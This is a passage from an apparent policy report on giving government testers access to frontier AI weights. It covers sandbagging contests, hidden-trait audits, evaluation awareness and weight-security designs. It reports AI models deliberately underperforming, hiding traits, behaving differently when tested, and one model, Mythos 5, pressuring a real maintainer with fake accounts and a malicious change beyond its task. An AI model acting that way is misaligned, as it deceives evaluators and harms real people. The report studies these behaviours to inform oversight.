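Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques but did not measure how much more auditors find with them. Gradients work best on image models, because a computer can change a pixel very slightly but cannot do the same to a word. The authors concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the more modest claim that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs. Such access carries less risk, and its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The paper leaves open when auditors need more.

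### What a model can do now

To measure a model's present ability, testers mainly need a version that attempts their tasks instead of refusing them. Developers already give CAISI such versions, with safeguards turned off, and can make the interface more informative without exposing the weights.

Testers can be given access to the model's chain of thought, the working text that many models write before they answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this text can help testers distinguish a refusal or an apparently poor performance from a real limit on ability.

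A developer can also reveal the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. If a model answers a question correctly in 3 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. For a one-word answer, testers who can see the probabilities can read the rate off directly. The probabilities help much less with a long task such as a break-in, where the model has to get hundreds of steps right. Revealing them also carries some risk, because someone could use them to work out details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues therefore class this as grey-box access, their term for a limited view of a model's internals.

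For this kind of question, time may limit testers more than depth of access does. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A team with five working days would probably learn more from three more weeks of interface access than from a copy of the weights it had no time to study.

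### What a thief could add

A safeguards-off test can badly underestimate what someone could do with stolen weights. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 versions of a small open model from Meta. Each version had been trained to lose knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that altered the weights or activations.

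The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of the dangerous knowledge. One of the most effective removal methods cut this to 26%, about the score expected from guessing. The best prompt-only attack raised the score to 28%, so a tester limited to an interface would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%. A small amount of further training had recovered nearly all of the knowledge.

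The authors also used fine-tuning to estimate how well a model would resist prompts not yet invented. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt. When UK AISI staff tried a private attack that most of their co-authors could not see, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 models. An agency could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate even for a model that will never leave the developer's servers.

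The experiment tested only one family of models, each with 8 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model. It measured knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. The fine-tuning recovered knowledge the models once had, so the study doesn't show how much new skill a hostile state could add.

Testers can run most experiments of this kind without holding the weights, as long as they have an interface that accepts their training examples without filtering out the dangerous ones. Charnock and colleagues count this as grey-box access. White-box access would also let testers change activations and choose exactly what the training rewards. But neither a short visit nor an ordinary fine-tuning service could reproduce what a state might do with months of work and a large data centre. An agency with its own copy of the weights could try, if it had comparable computers and staff.

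### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do. A developer might train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests, or the model might learn to fail them without the developer intending it. In principle, sandbagging is the strongest case for deeper access, because an evaluator using only an interface can't distinguish a model that sandbags well from one that lacks the ability.

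*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, run by the UK AISI with outside partners, to see whether testers could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A red team prepared five models, of which two were sandbagging and three were harmless. It had trained two of the harmless models to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might arouse suspicion. One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model unless its input contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers.

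In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are small programs that check a model's activations for signs of deception. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes had correctly flagged Cedar, but they had also reacted to the double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

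In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Cedar's scores jumped after the team trained it on a single correct answer to a test question. The team correctly flagged Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but it withdrew its correct suspicion of Oak and finished with two right out of five. It had run out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise, which later analysis suggested would have exposed the model.

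Training on one correct example restored the full ability of both sandbagging models on every test. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter much to an agency worried about weapons, because it needs to know how capable the model is, and the higher score is the better estimate whatever caused the lower one.

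The blue team held the weights in both phases, so the contest compared techniques rather than levels of access. A tester could use the most successful technique through a fine-tuning interface. However, the example had to come from the task under test, and training on other tasks did not reliably work. For a question about nuclear weapon design, perhaps only scientists at a national laboratory could write a correct example, and it would be classified, so they could not upload it to an ordinary commercial service. This is a better argument for bringing the weights to the government than any of the probe results.

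The result may also be too optimistic. Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may restore abilities locked behind a password more easily than abilities that a model withholds for reasons of its own. If a frontier model can do something that no person or other model can, testers will also have no correct examples to fine-tune it on.

### Where white-box methods did no better

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more systematically, though for a different kind of concealment. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden traits, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and offered up to ten guesses about its trait.

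With ordinary chat, the investigator found the trait in 35.5% of its attempts. The three best tools were all black-box. Each used a second AI model to write many varied inputs, for example by supplying the opening words of the target's reply, and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools modestly raised the average success rate on some of the models that were easier to audit, from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, which altered activations to make the target more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

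These results may reflect the investigator's skill more than the information in the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator ignored, lost among irrelevant signals or failed to turn into a guess. Human specialists might have used that evidence better. The traits it was looking for were habits and loyalties, not concealed abilities. Even so, an agency that demanded weights now would have to rely on tools much like these.

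Results from other comparisons are also "mixed," according to the review of earlier work in *Telling FIBS* (2026). For example, probes matched or beat black-box monitors at catching models that lied in reply to unsafe requests, but white-box methods gave an auditing agent no advantage. The paper also reports that its own probes were highly effective.

One promising way to detect sandbagging is to change the model's weights at random. The changes should make the model perform worse, so if its score goes up, they may have disrupted whatever was holding it back. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) lists this as one of five detection approaches and notes that it requires access to the weights. Taylor and colleagues tried a version after their contest, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. It looked useful, but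 they found no strong evidence that it would have changed the contest's outcome.

### Models that detect a test

A model can also mislead testers by behaving well only when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

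Testers with white-box access can try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, a method called steering. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering made a model with 8 billion weights worse at telling tests from real use. Random patterns did not have the same effects, so steering was not just disrupting the model in general. But steering also made the model slightly less accurate on ordinary tasks, which is a problem for an agency trying to measure the model's best performance.

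Telling the model that it is not being tested may work better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measured how often a model produced a marker that was sensitive to whether the situation looked like a test. Adding a sentence that said the scenario was not an evaluation brought the rate close to zero, a larger effect than any steering method achieved. Anyone can add such a sentence through an interface, although a more capable model might not treat it as true.

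A more realistic test can also help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute tested whether several Anthropic models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The models did little better than chance when asked to tell its test runs from records of real use. The institute still warned that test awareness somewhat complicated its results.

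### What government testers found without the weights

UK AISI's most detailed published investigation of 2026 shows how much testers can learn without looking inside a model. It examined a cyber test the institute ran in July, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the exercise. The model submitted a malicious change to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it described its targets as simulated.

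In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode in a simulation. They had the models' full chains of thought, and developers' cyber filters were off. They edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

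After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the team added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

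These experiments required control over the model's input and access to its reasoning, but not to its weights. The findings would matter to any agency deciding whether a model was safe to release. They also show why chains of thought are imperfect evidence. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that its target was simulated, and a monitor that accepted those reasons could have allowed the attack.

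The investigators did reach the limits of their access. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. White-box access might have improved this government test by letting them steer the model, but the institute is instead working on more realistic simulations. The investigators also could not establish why Mythos 5's actions differed from its stated judgement. They suspected that its safety training had carried over poorly to long tasks, but checking this would have required detailed information about the training process, which an agency that received only the weights would also lack.

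### Inspecting the weights without keeping them

Most of the techniques that need white-box access do not need custody of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. They compare it with unrestricted access across a long list of techniques, including fine-tuning, gradient-based attacks and the study of activations. Auditors could use all of these under either arrangement.

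Such an interface is still hard to build. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet combined full flexibility with good security, because some combinations of outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could instead work at the developer's offices, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites.

Brundage and colleagues, who would give auditors deeper access in return for greater assurance, define four levels for audits of AI companies:

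| Assurance | Access to models | Usual length | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Black-box, with chains of thought, word probabilities and the option to switch off filters | A few weeks to a few months | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out |
| Moderate | Grey-box, with the ability to remove all safeguards | Months | Problems in systems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
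| High | White-box, for all the company's models | Several years | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| Very high | Inspection of weights, training data and deployment settings, backed by tamper-evident records | Continuous | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

Brundage and colleagues place investigations of sandbagging at the moderate level, where auditors can see some of a model's internals. They think the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Even at the highest level, they ask that auditors be able to inspect the weights, not possess them.

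Supporters of custody can still point to three advantages. The most persuasive is that an agency could test a model with material that cannot leave government systems, such as a correct worked example from weapons research. Those tests would require a copy of the weights on government systems, but other tests would not, and the agency would not necessarily have to control the copy.

Custody also keeps the tests out of the developer's logs. A company that could see the questions could train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments where the company can't watch or influence the tests. This might give the same protection without transferring the weights, but until such environments can handle frontier models, custody has an advantage here.

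The remaining claim, that custody proves the public gets the tested model, is weaker. A copy in a government data centre does not show what the developer's servers are running. The agency would have to send the same questions to both and compare the answers, allowing for filters and hidden instructions in the public product. Auditors without a copy could do something similar by recording a statistical signature of the model's answers during the test and looking for it again after release, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

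### An experiment that could settle the question

AuditBench comes closest to a fair comparison because it gave the same investigator different tools to use on the same models. But those models had hidden traits rather than hidden abilities, and the investigator was a small AI model. The sandbagging contest had human testers and hidden abilities, but only one blue team.

A better experiment would combine the two. Researchers would prepare several dozen models close to the frontier, some of them sandbagging, and would know each model's true ability. They would then randomly assign equally skilled teams to a safeguards-off interface, the same interface with fine-tuning, white-box access on the developer's machines, or custody of the weights. With the same time and computing power, each team would identify the sandbagging models and estimate every model's true ability. Teams would lose points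 for flagging harmless models.

The experiment would need about 90 independent verdicts at each level of access to have a good chance of detecting a difference if teams were right half the time through an interface and 70% of the time with white-box access. The blue team in the sandbagging contest gave five verdicts per phase. AI investigators could supply most of the verdicts cheaply, and human teams could repeat a sample to check that the results held for people.

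To isolate the value of custody, those teams would get the same tools as the white-box teams. On half the models, they would also get correct worked examples that the other teams could not upload. These examples would stand in for classified material. If those teams did better only on those models, the results would support a duty to deliver weights only for classified tests. If the fine-tuning interface did as well as white-box access, Congress would have little reason to require inspection of the weights for this purpose.

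## Can weights be shared without raising the risk of theft?

A copy of a model in a government data centre gives thieves a second place to steal it from. The agency may guard its copy better than the developer guards the original, but the developer still has the original, so the extra copy adds to the total risk.

Some invented numbers show by how much. Suppose spies have a 5% chance each year of stealing a model from its developer and a 3% chance of stealing it from an agency. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is:

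1 − 0.95 × 0.97 = 7.85%

Giving the agency a copy raises the risk of theft by more than half, even though the agency is the safer holder. If the agency deletes its copy after 30 days, and its risk is even throughout the year, the chance of theft from the agency in that time is 1 − 0.97^(30/365), or about 0.25%. The total risk falls to about 5.24%, so deletion removes more than 90% of the added risk.

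That figure is probably too optimistic, because a spy who broke into the agency's network last year could steal the weights on the day they arrive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), warns that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. If the agency's 3% risk of theft came entirely from intruders already inside, a 30-day loan would be as dangerous as a year-long one. An agency that tested models from five developers would also be keeping all their weights in one place, where a single break-in could expose them all.

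Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information, under carefully controlled terms, with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (people paid to look for security holes). But a thief could still use stolen weights after leaked accounts had gone out of date.

### How thieves could take weights

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They range from routine methods, such as exploiting outdated software, to bribing staff, picking up a computer's stray electronic signals and breaking in with weapons. Strong defences against some of these attacks do not make up for weak defences against others. Another method on the list is to find "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", which is what a badly protected government copy would be.

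RAND also defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them harder; two independent layers of defence |
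| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence; eight layers |

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from national-security agencies to reach it. Its experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

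A government copy used only for testing can stay offline, while a developer's commercial model has to serve customers over the internet. An agency might therefore reach a security level that the developer cannot reach for its own product.

There is little public evidence about how secure developers are. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the framework to research methods and design know-how. It says the measures at the lower levels match good practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". This is a cautious guess about the lower levels, and it does not show whether any developer could keep out a determined state.

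### The government's record

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civil service, disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. The hackers had used a contractor's login. In December 2024 the Treasury told Congress that hackers backed by the Chinese state had reached staff computers and unclassified documents, using a key stolen from a company that provided remote technical support.

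Supporters of delivery can reply that these were ordinary office networks. An agency would presumably keep weights on a classified network, which has no direct connection to the public internet and admits only people with clearances. A stolen key to a remote-support service would not give access to such a network. This is a good reply to the personnel and Treasury cases, but it does not account for losses at the intelligence agencies.

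The NSA, which would receive access to models under the American AI Security Act and Warner's July bill, has had its own hacking tools stolen. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016 and released more in 2017. Attackers soon built some of the tools into two destructive programs, WannaCry and NotPetya. RAND reports that WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and that NotPetya cost more than $10 billion. The government has never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

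In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking tools that an employee had copied from an isolated network. The CIA's internal review, parts of which became public in 2020, estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, one-seventeenth of the upper estimate, so the size of the files may not be much protection against an insider.

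These cases show that classification alone is not enough, but they don't show that the government is worse at security than AI companies. RAND's examples of serious breaches include breaches at Google and Microsoft, and it counts at least one case in which a leading AI model of its time leaked irreversibly. Testing bodies are also still improving their defences. On 1 October 2026, the UK AISI published an update on recent security changes to its frontier evaluations "and the work that remains".

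### The evaluator has secrets too

An agency also has things to hide from the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty with sets. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other party, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when both of these overlaps contain something:

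P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In a classified weapons test, the weights could be in the first overlap, because the developer wants to protect them and the agency wants to examine them. The test questions could be in the second. The developer may not need to read the questions for their own sake, but it wants to know that the testers are staying within the agreed limits, and watching the testers would reveal the questions.

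If the test questions leaked, they could directly help a weapons maker. A developer could also train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the results meaningless. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer would have little need for such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

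Secrecy also has a drawback for evaluators. After an early outside test of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this but think evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access or more information about the model.

They suggest that a neutral intermediary could see both sides' material and tell each party only what it needs to know. This would require no new technology, but the intermediary would become another possible target for thieves. They also warn that a badly designed legal duty could reverse today's imbalance, in which developers can refuse evaluators' terms, and seriously weaken model security.

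### Testing on the developer's systems

In the simplest arrangement, evaluators work at terminals connected to the developer's machines, where named people may run certain operations but may not copy the weights.

Testing by a visiting team creates no new copy of the weights, but it adds insiders. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk but disagreed about how many people could safely have access to weights. Some wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, a group that a visiting team of a dozen would noticeably enlarge.

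A hardware limit on outgoing data could slow the theft of weights. If a model takes up two terabytes and the connection allows 10 kilobytes per second, which is plenty for text answers, copying the whole model would take more than six years. But evaluators who study activations may need to move far more data, and at 10 megabytes per second, copying the model would take about 56 hours. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether rate limits work and whether they would interfere too much with legitimate use.

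This should be the cheapest design, since the developer already has the computers and engineers, and the agency mainly pays for staff and a secure room. But the agency gives up privacy, because the developer can potentially read every question and see every experiment. Some developers promise certain customers that they will not keep those customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could check this. The agency might accept that risk for a general hacking test, but not for classified nuclear questions.

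### A secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It can also use a secret key, installed at the factory, to sign a digital fingerprint of the software the enclave is running. In a check called attestation, an outsider compares this fingerprint with the expected one to find out whether anyone has changed the software.

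A test in an enclave would work roughly as follows:

1. One party supplies the machine and starts the agreed software.
2. Both parties check the fingerprint.
3. The developer sends its weights and code over an encrypted connection, and the evaluator sends its questions.
4. Each party reviews and approves the code that will run.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down, which destroys its memory key.

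The enclave hides the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. Both still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the company that operates the computer not to collude against them. They also have to trust the software, since a program inside the enclave could send secrets out. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) addresses this software risk by letting each side hide parts of its code if the enclave can verify that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which sends data elsewhere.

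*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, a 2024 pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's secret one, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's confidential datasets. Agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally keep secret.

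In 2026 two groups tested Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI-auditing nonprofit, used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

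AVERI knowingly accepted weaker protection than that description suggests. Google owned the model, ran the cloud that hosted the enclave and provided the service that verified the fingerprint, so the evaluators had to trust the company whose model they were testing. They also could not inspect all of the model's code, because the team decided that rebuilding the model entirely from open-source parts would take too much engineering.

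*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's own account, recommends the method for highly sensitive tests, including those by government bodies. An agency with classified questions should probably ask for more than AVERI did. It could choose a cloud provider with no connection to the developer and have specialists with security clearances inspect the hidden code.

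Encryption adds less than 5% in computing overhead, according to Trask and colleagues, who take the figure from the chip maker Nvidia. They think the larger burden is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. White-box research would add to that burden, because investigators often change an experiment after seeing the last result. At half an hour per approval, 200 experiments would need 100 hours of meetings, unless the parties approved them in batches.

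The 2026 test also ran on a single Nvidia chip. The largest models need many chips, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between them could reveal information about a model. Enclaves have also been vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025 academic researchers attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to servers' memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. An intelligence agency with the machines in its own building would have the same physical access, so an enclave protects a developer better when someone other than the agency owns the hardware.

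The technology is nevertheless improving quickly. In mid-2024 RAND described this kind of computing as promising but not ready for production. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service and a design published by Anthropic as signs that running language models in enclaves is "becoming operationally feasible". The US agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and other parties' data.

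### An isolated government network

With full custody, the agency would build or rent a data centre with no outside connection. The developer would encrypt the weights, and a courier could carry them there on a drive. Agency staff would check the files for malicious code, load the model and run their tests. A reviewer would approve any results before they left the building. The agency would wipe the model after the tests.

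Running the model on the agency's own isolated network is the best design for classified material, because the developer would see none of the questions. But the agency's testers and system administrators could read the weights, unless the model also ran in an enclave. Isolation would not stop a bribed employee, and repairs, software updates and occasional transfers by portable drive could still give attackers a way in. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes attacks on isolated networks. One of its examples of a serious breach is the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, in which malicious software reached equipment with no internet connection.

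This is probably the most expensive design that could work today. The agency would need its own AI chips, a building that met high security standards, and engineers with security clearances who could run unfamiliar models. The weights alone might not be enough. Google's engineers could not easily separate a fairly small Gemini model from the company's private software, so other developers might have to hand over a lot of secret code too. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of frontier weights to keep its test questions secret.

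### A copy that neither side can use alone

The developer could instead split every weight into two random-looking shares and give the agency one of them. Suppose a weight is 7 and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 107 counts as 7. The developer picks 58 at random, keeps it, and gives the agency 49, because the two add up to 107. The agency can't learn anything about the weight from 49 alone, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 99.

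The two sides can calculate without putting the weight back together. To multiply it by an input of 3, the developer computes 58 × 3 = 174, which counts as 74. The agency computes 49 × 3 = 147, which counts as 47. The two results add up to 121, which counts as 21, the correct answer to 7 × 3.

In this example both sides know the input. To keep its questions secret, the agency would have to split them as well, and multiplying two split numbers requires the sides to exchange messages. The network's other operations, such as the function each neuron applies to its total, also require messages. A large model performs hundreds of billions of multiplications to produce one word. With present methods, the computation and messaging would probably make long tests of a frontier model impractical.

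A related method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate directly on encrypted numbers. The agency could hold encrypted weights while the developer kept the key, but this is also extremely slow for large models. Encrypting the file and splitting the key between the agency and the developer would take much less computation. This would protect the weights in storage, but some machine would have to decrypt them to run the model, so it works best combined with an enclave.

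Splitting would almost eliminate the added risk of theft, since a thief who stole the agency's share would have only random numbers. In the invented example, the total risk would stay close to 5%, because the developer would still have an ordinary copy to serve its customers. But the agency would lose some independence. It could not run a test without the developer's machines, and the developer could stop taking part at any time. The agency would also see only the outputs that both sides agreed to reveal, which would make it hard to explore the model's internals.

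### Rules for handling the weights

A statute that allowed delivery would need rules for each of these dangers, whereas S. 2938 sets no security standard for the weights. Congress could include clauses along these lines:

- Before requesting a copy, the agency must explain in writing why a test on the developer's systems or in an enclave would not answer its question.
- An independent body must certify the facility before any weights arrive. If no certified facility exists, the duty to deliver is suspended, and the developer may release its model without a penalty.
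- The agency may keep one copy, on listed machines, with no backups. Only named people may use it, and two of them must approve any transfer.
- The agency must delete the copy by a fixed date and give the developer proof. It can ask for the weights again if it needs another test.
- Contractors and other agencies must follow the same rules, and nobody may pass the weights on without written permission.
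- The agency must tell the developer and the congressional intelligence committees within 24 hours if it suspects a theft.
- The developer may not record the agency's questions or use them in training.

Certification needs a standard, and Congress would have to tell an agency to write it, because RAND intended its levels as guidance, not as rules that companies could comply with. The standard should be at least as strict as the developer's own, and level 4 would be a sensible minimum if the government expects foreign states to try to steal the model.

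Fast notice of a theft would not bring the weights back, but it would give defenders time to prepare for whatever the model can do. Under the deletion rule, the agency would have to request an old model's weights again to try a new testing method on it. That seems acceptable given how much a short holding period can reduce the risk of theft. However, a short holding period works only if the agency also checks its network for intruders before each delivery.

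### Bills on protecting weights

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* could help produce such a standard. Representative Darin LaHood and three colleagues introduced it in June 2025 as H.R. 3919. It would direct the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center to write a "playbook" for defending advanced AI against theft. The playbook would identify which information and components would help adversaries most if stolen, according to LegisTrack's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*. It would also consider how involved the government would need to be in protecting highly advanced systems.

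Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a companion bill. According to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*, the NSA would have to recommend protections for weights and consult the national laboratories, among others. It would have to report to Congress 180 days after enactment and again a year later, with a public version of each report. If a duty to deliver weights began before the second report, about 18 months after enactment, it would take effect before the government had finished its own advice on protecting them.

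The Senate bill, S. 3202, applies mainly to the government, and Congress had not enacted it as of February 2026, according to *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The bill's guidance would help developers but would not bind them. The guidance is not designed for weights in government custody, though the NSA could apply much of it to its own buildings.

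The June draft of the Great American AI Act proposed a different check, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would have examined the security measures protecting model weights. Such an audit could reduce the guesswork about which security level developers have reached. Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors check the same measures, because they consider model theft one of the main risks an audit should cover. If Congress also required developers to deliver weights, it could have the Accountability Office inspect the agencies' copies and publish a summary, since developers normally could not inspect a classified facility themselves.

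## What existing laws already let governments demand

On 14 September 2026 President Trump dismissed calls for new AI laws, writing, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) said it was unclear which powers he meant. Acharya and Jackson's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* reported him saying that the government had already used its tools on Anthropic's chief executive. He probably meant the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June.

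That episode supports Trump if he meant that the government can stop a company from offering a model, although the legal basis was doubtful. For a testing programme, officials instead need the power to examine a model before release, when nobody suspects the company of anything. Criminal law does not give them that power. A prosecutor can ask a judge for a warrant to search a developer's files, perhaps including the weights, but must show probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime.

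### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could direct industry towards national defence. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies, require reports, and inspect their records, premises and property when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The president can also use this power to study whether American industry can support the country's defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials must keep its information secret unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

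President Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Their developers had to report:

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the weights, and the physical and digital security measures around them
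- the results of their red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer

The order required companies to report on their weights but not to hand them over. Officials might learn that a company kept copies in three data centres and let 40 employees use them, but they could not run the model. The test results also came from the company's own testers. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly and given companies 30 days to answer follow-up questions. It had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

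Trump's revocation left section 705 untouched, so a later president could require the reports again without asking Congress, as long as the Act was still in force. A president might go further and try to use the section to get the weights. Government lawyers could argue that weights are information, or that the files containing them are company property that officials may inspect. The property argument might let officials examine the model on site, but "inspection" does not naturally mean taking a copy. The demand would also have to serve the purposes of the Act. The number of AI chips a company owns plainly bears on industrial capacity, but it is much less obvious that a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen does.

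The Act also lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and fulfil them before other orders. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models. The Commerce Department's rules for these orders let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. A developer that sells access through an interface might therefore have to sell that access to a testing agency, but could argue that it does not sell weights to anyone. That argument is weaker if the developer already installs its models on other companies' clouds.

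The original Act contained the more direct power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Most of what remains of the Defense Production Act is temporary. It lapsed in October and November 2025 before Congress revived it, with a new expiry date of 30 September 2026. The stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September funds the government through 11 December and extends a range of other programmes, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the Act, and neighbouring sections used the 11 December date. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that the administration was still planning to spend the Act's money in October. The Act was therefore probably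 still in force in early December and due to expire again within days.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the provisions exempt from expiry, and section 705 is not among them. Under the section's wording, the power to demand information continues for two years after the Act is no longer in effect, but a company could argue that the power ends when the section expires. A pending bill would extend the Act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Until Congress passes it, a testing programme based on section 705 would depend on repeated short extensions.

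### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026).

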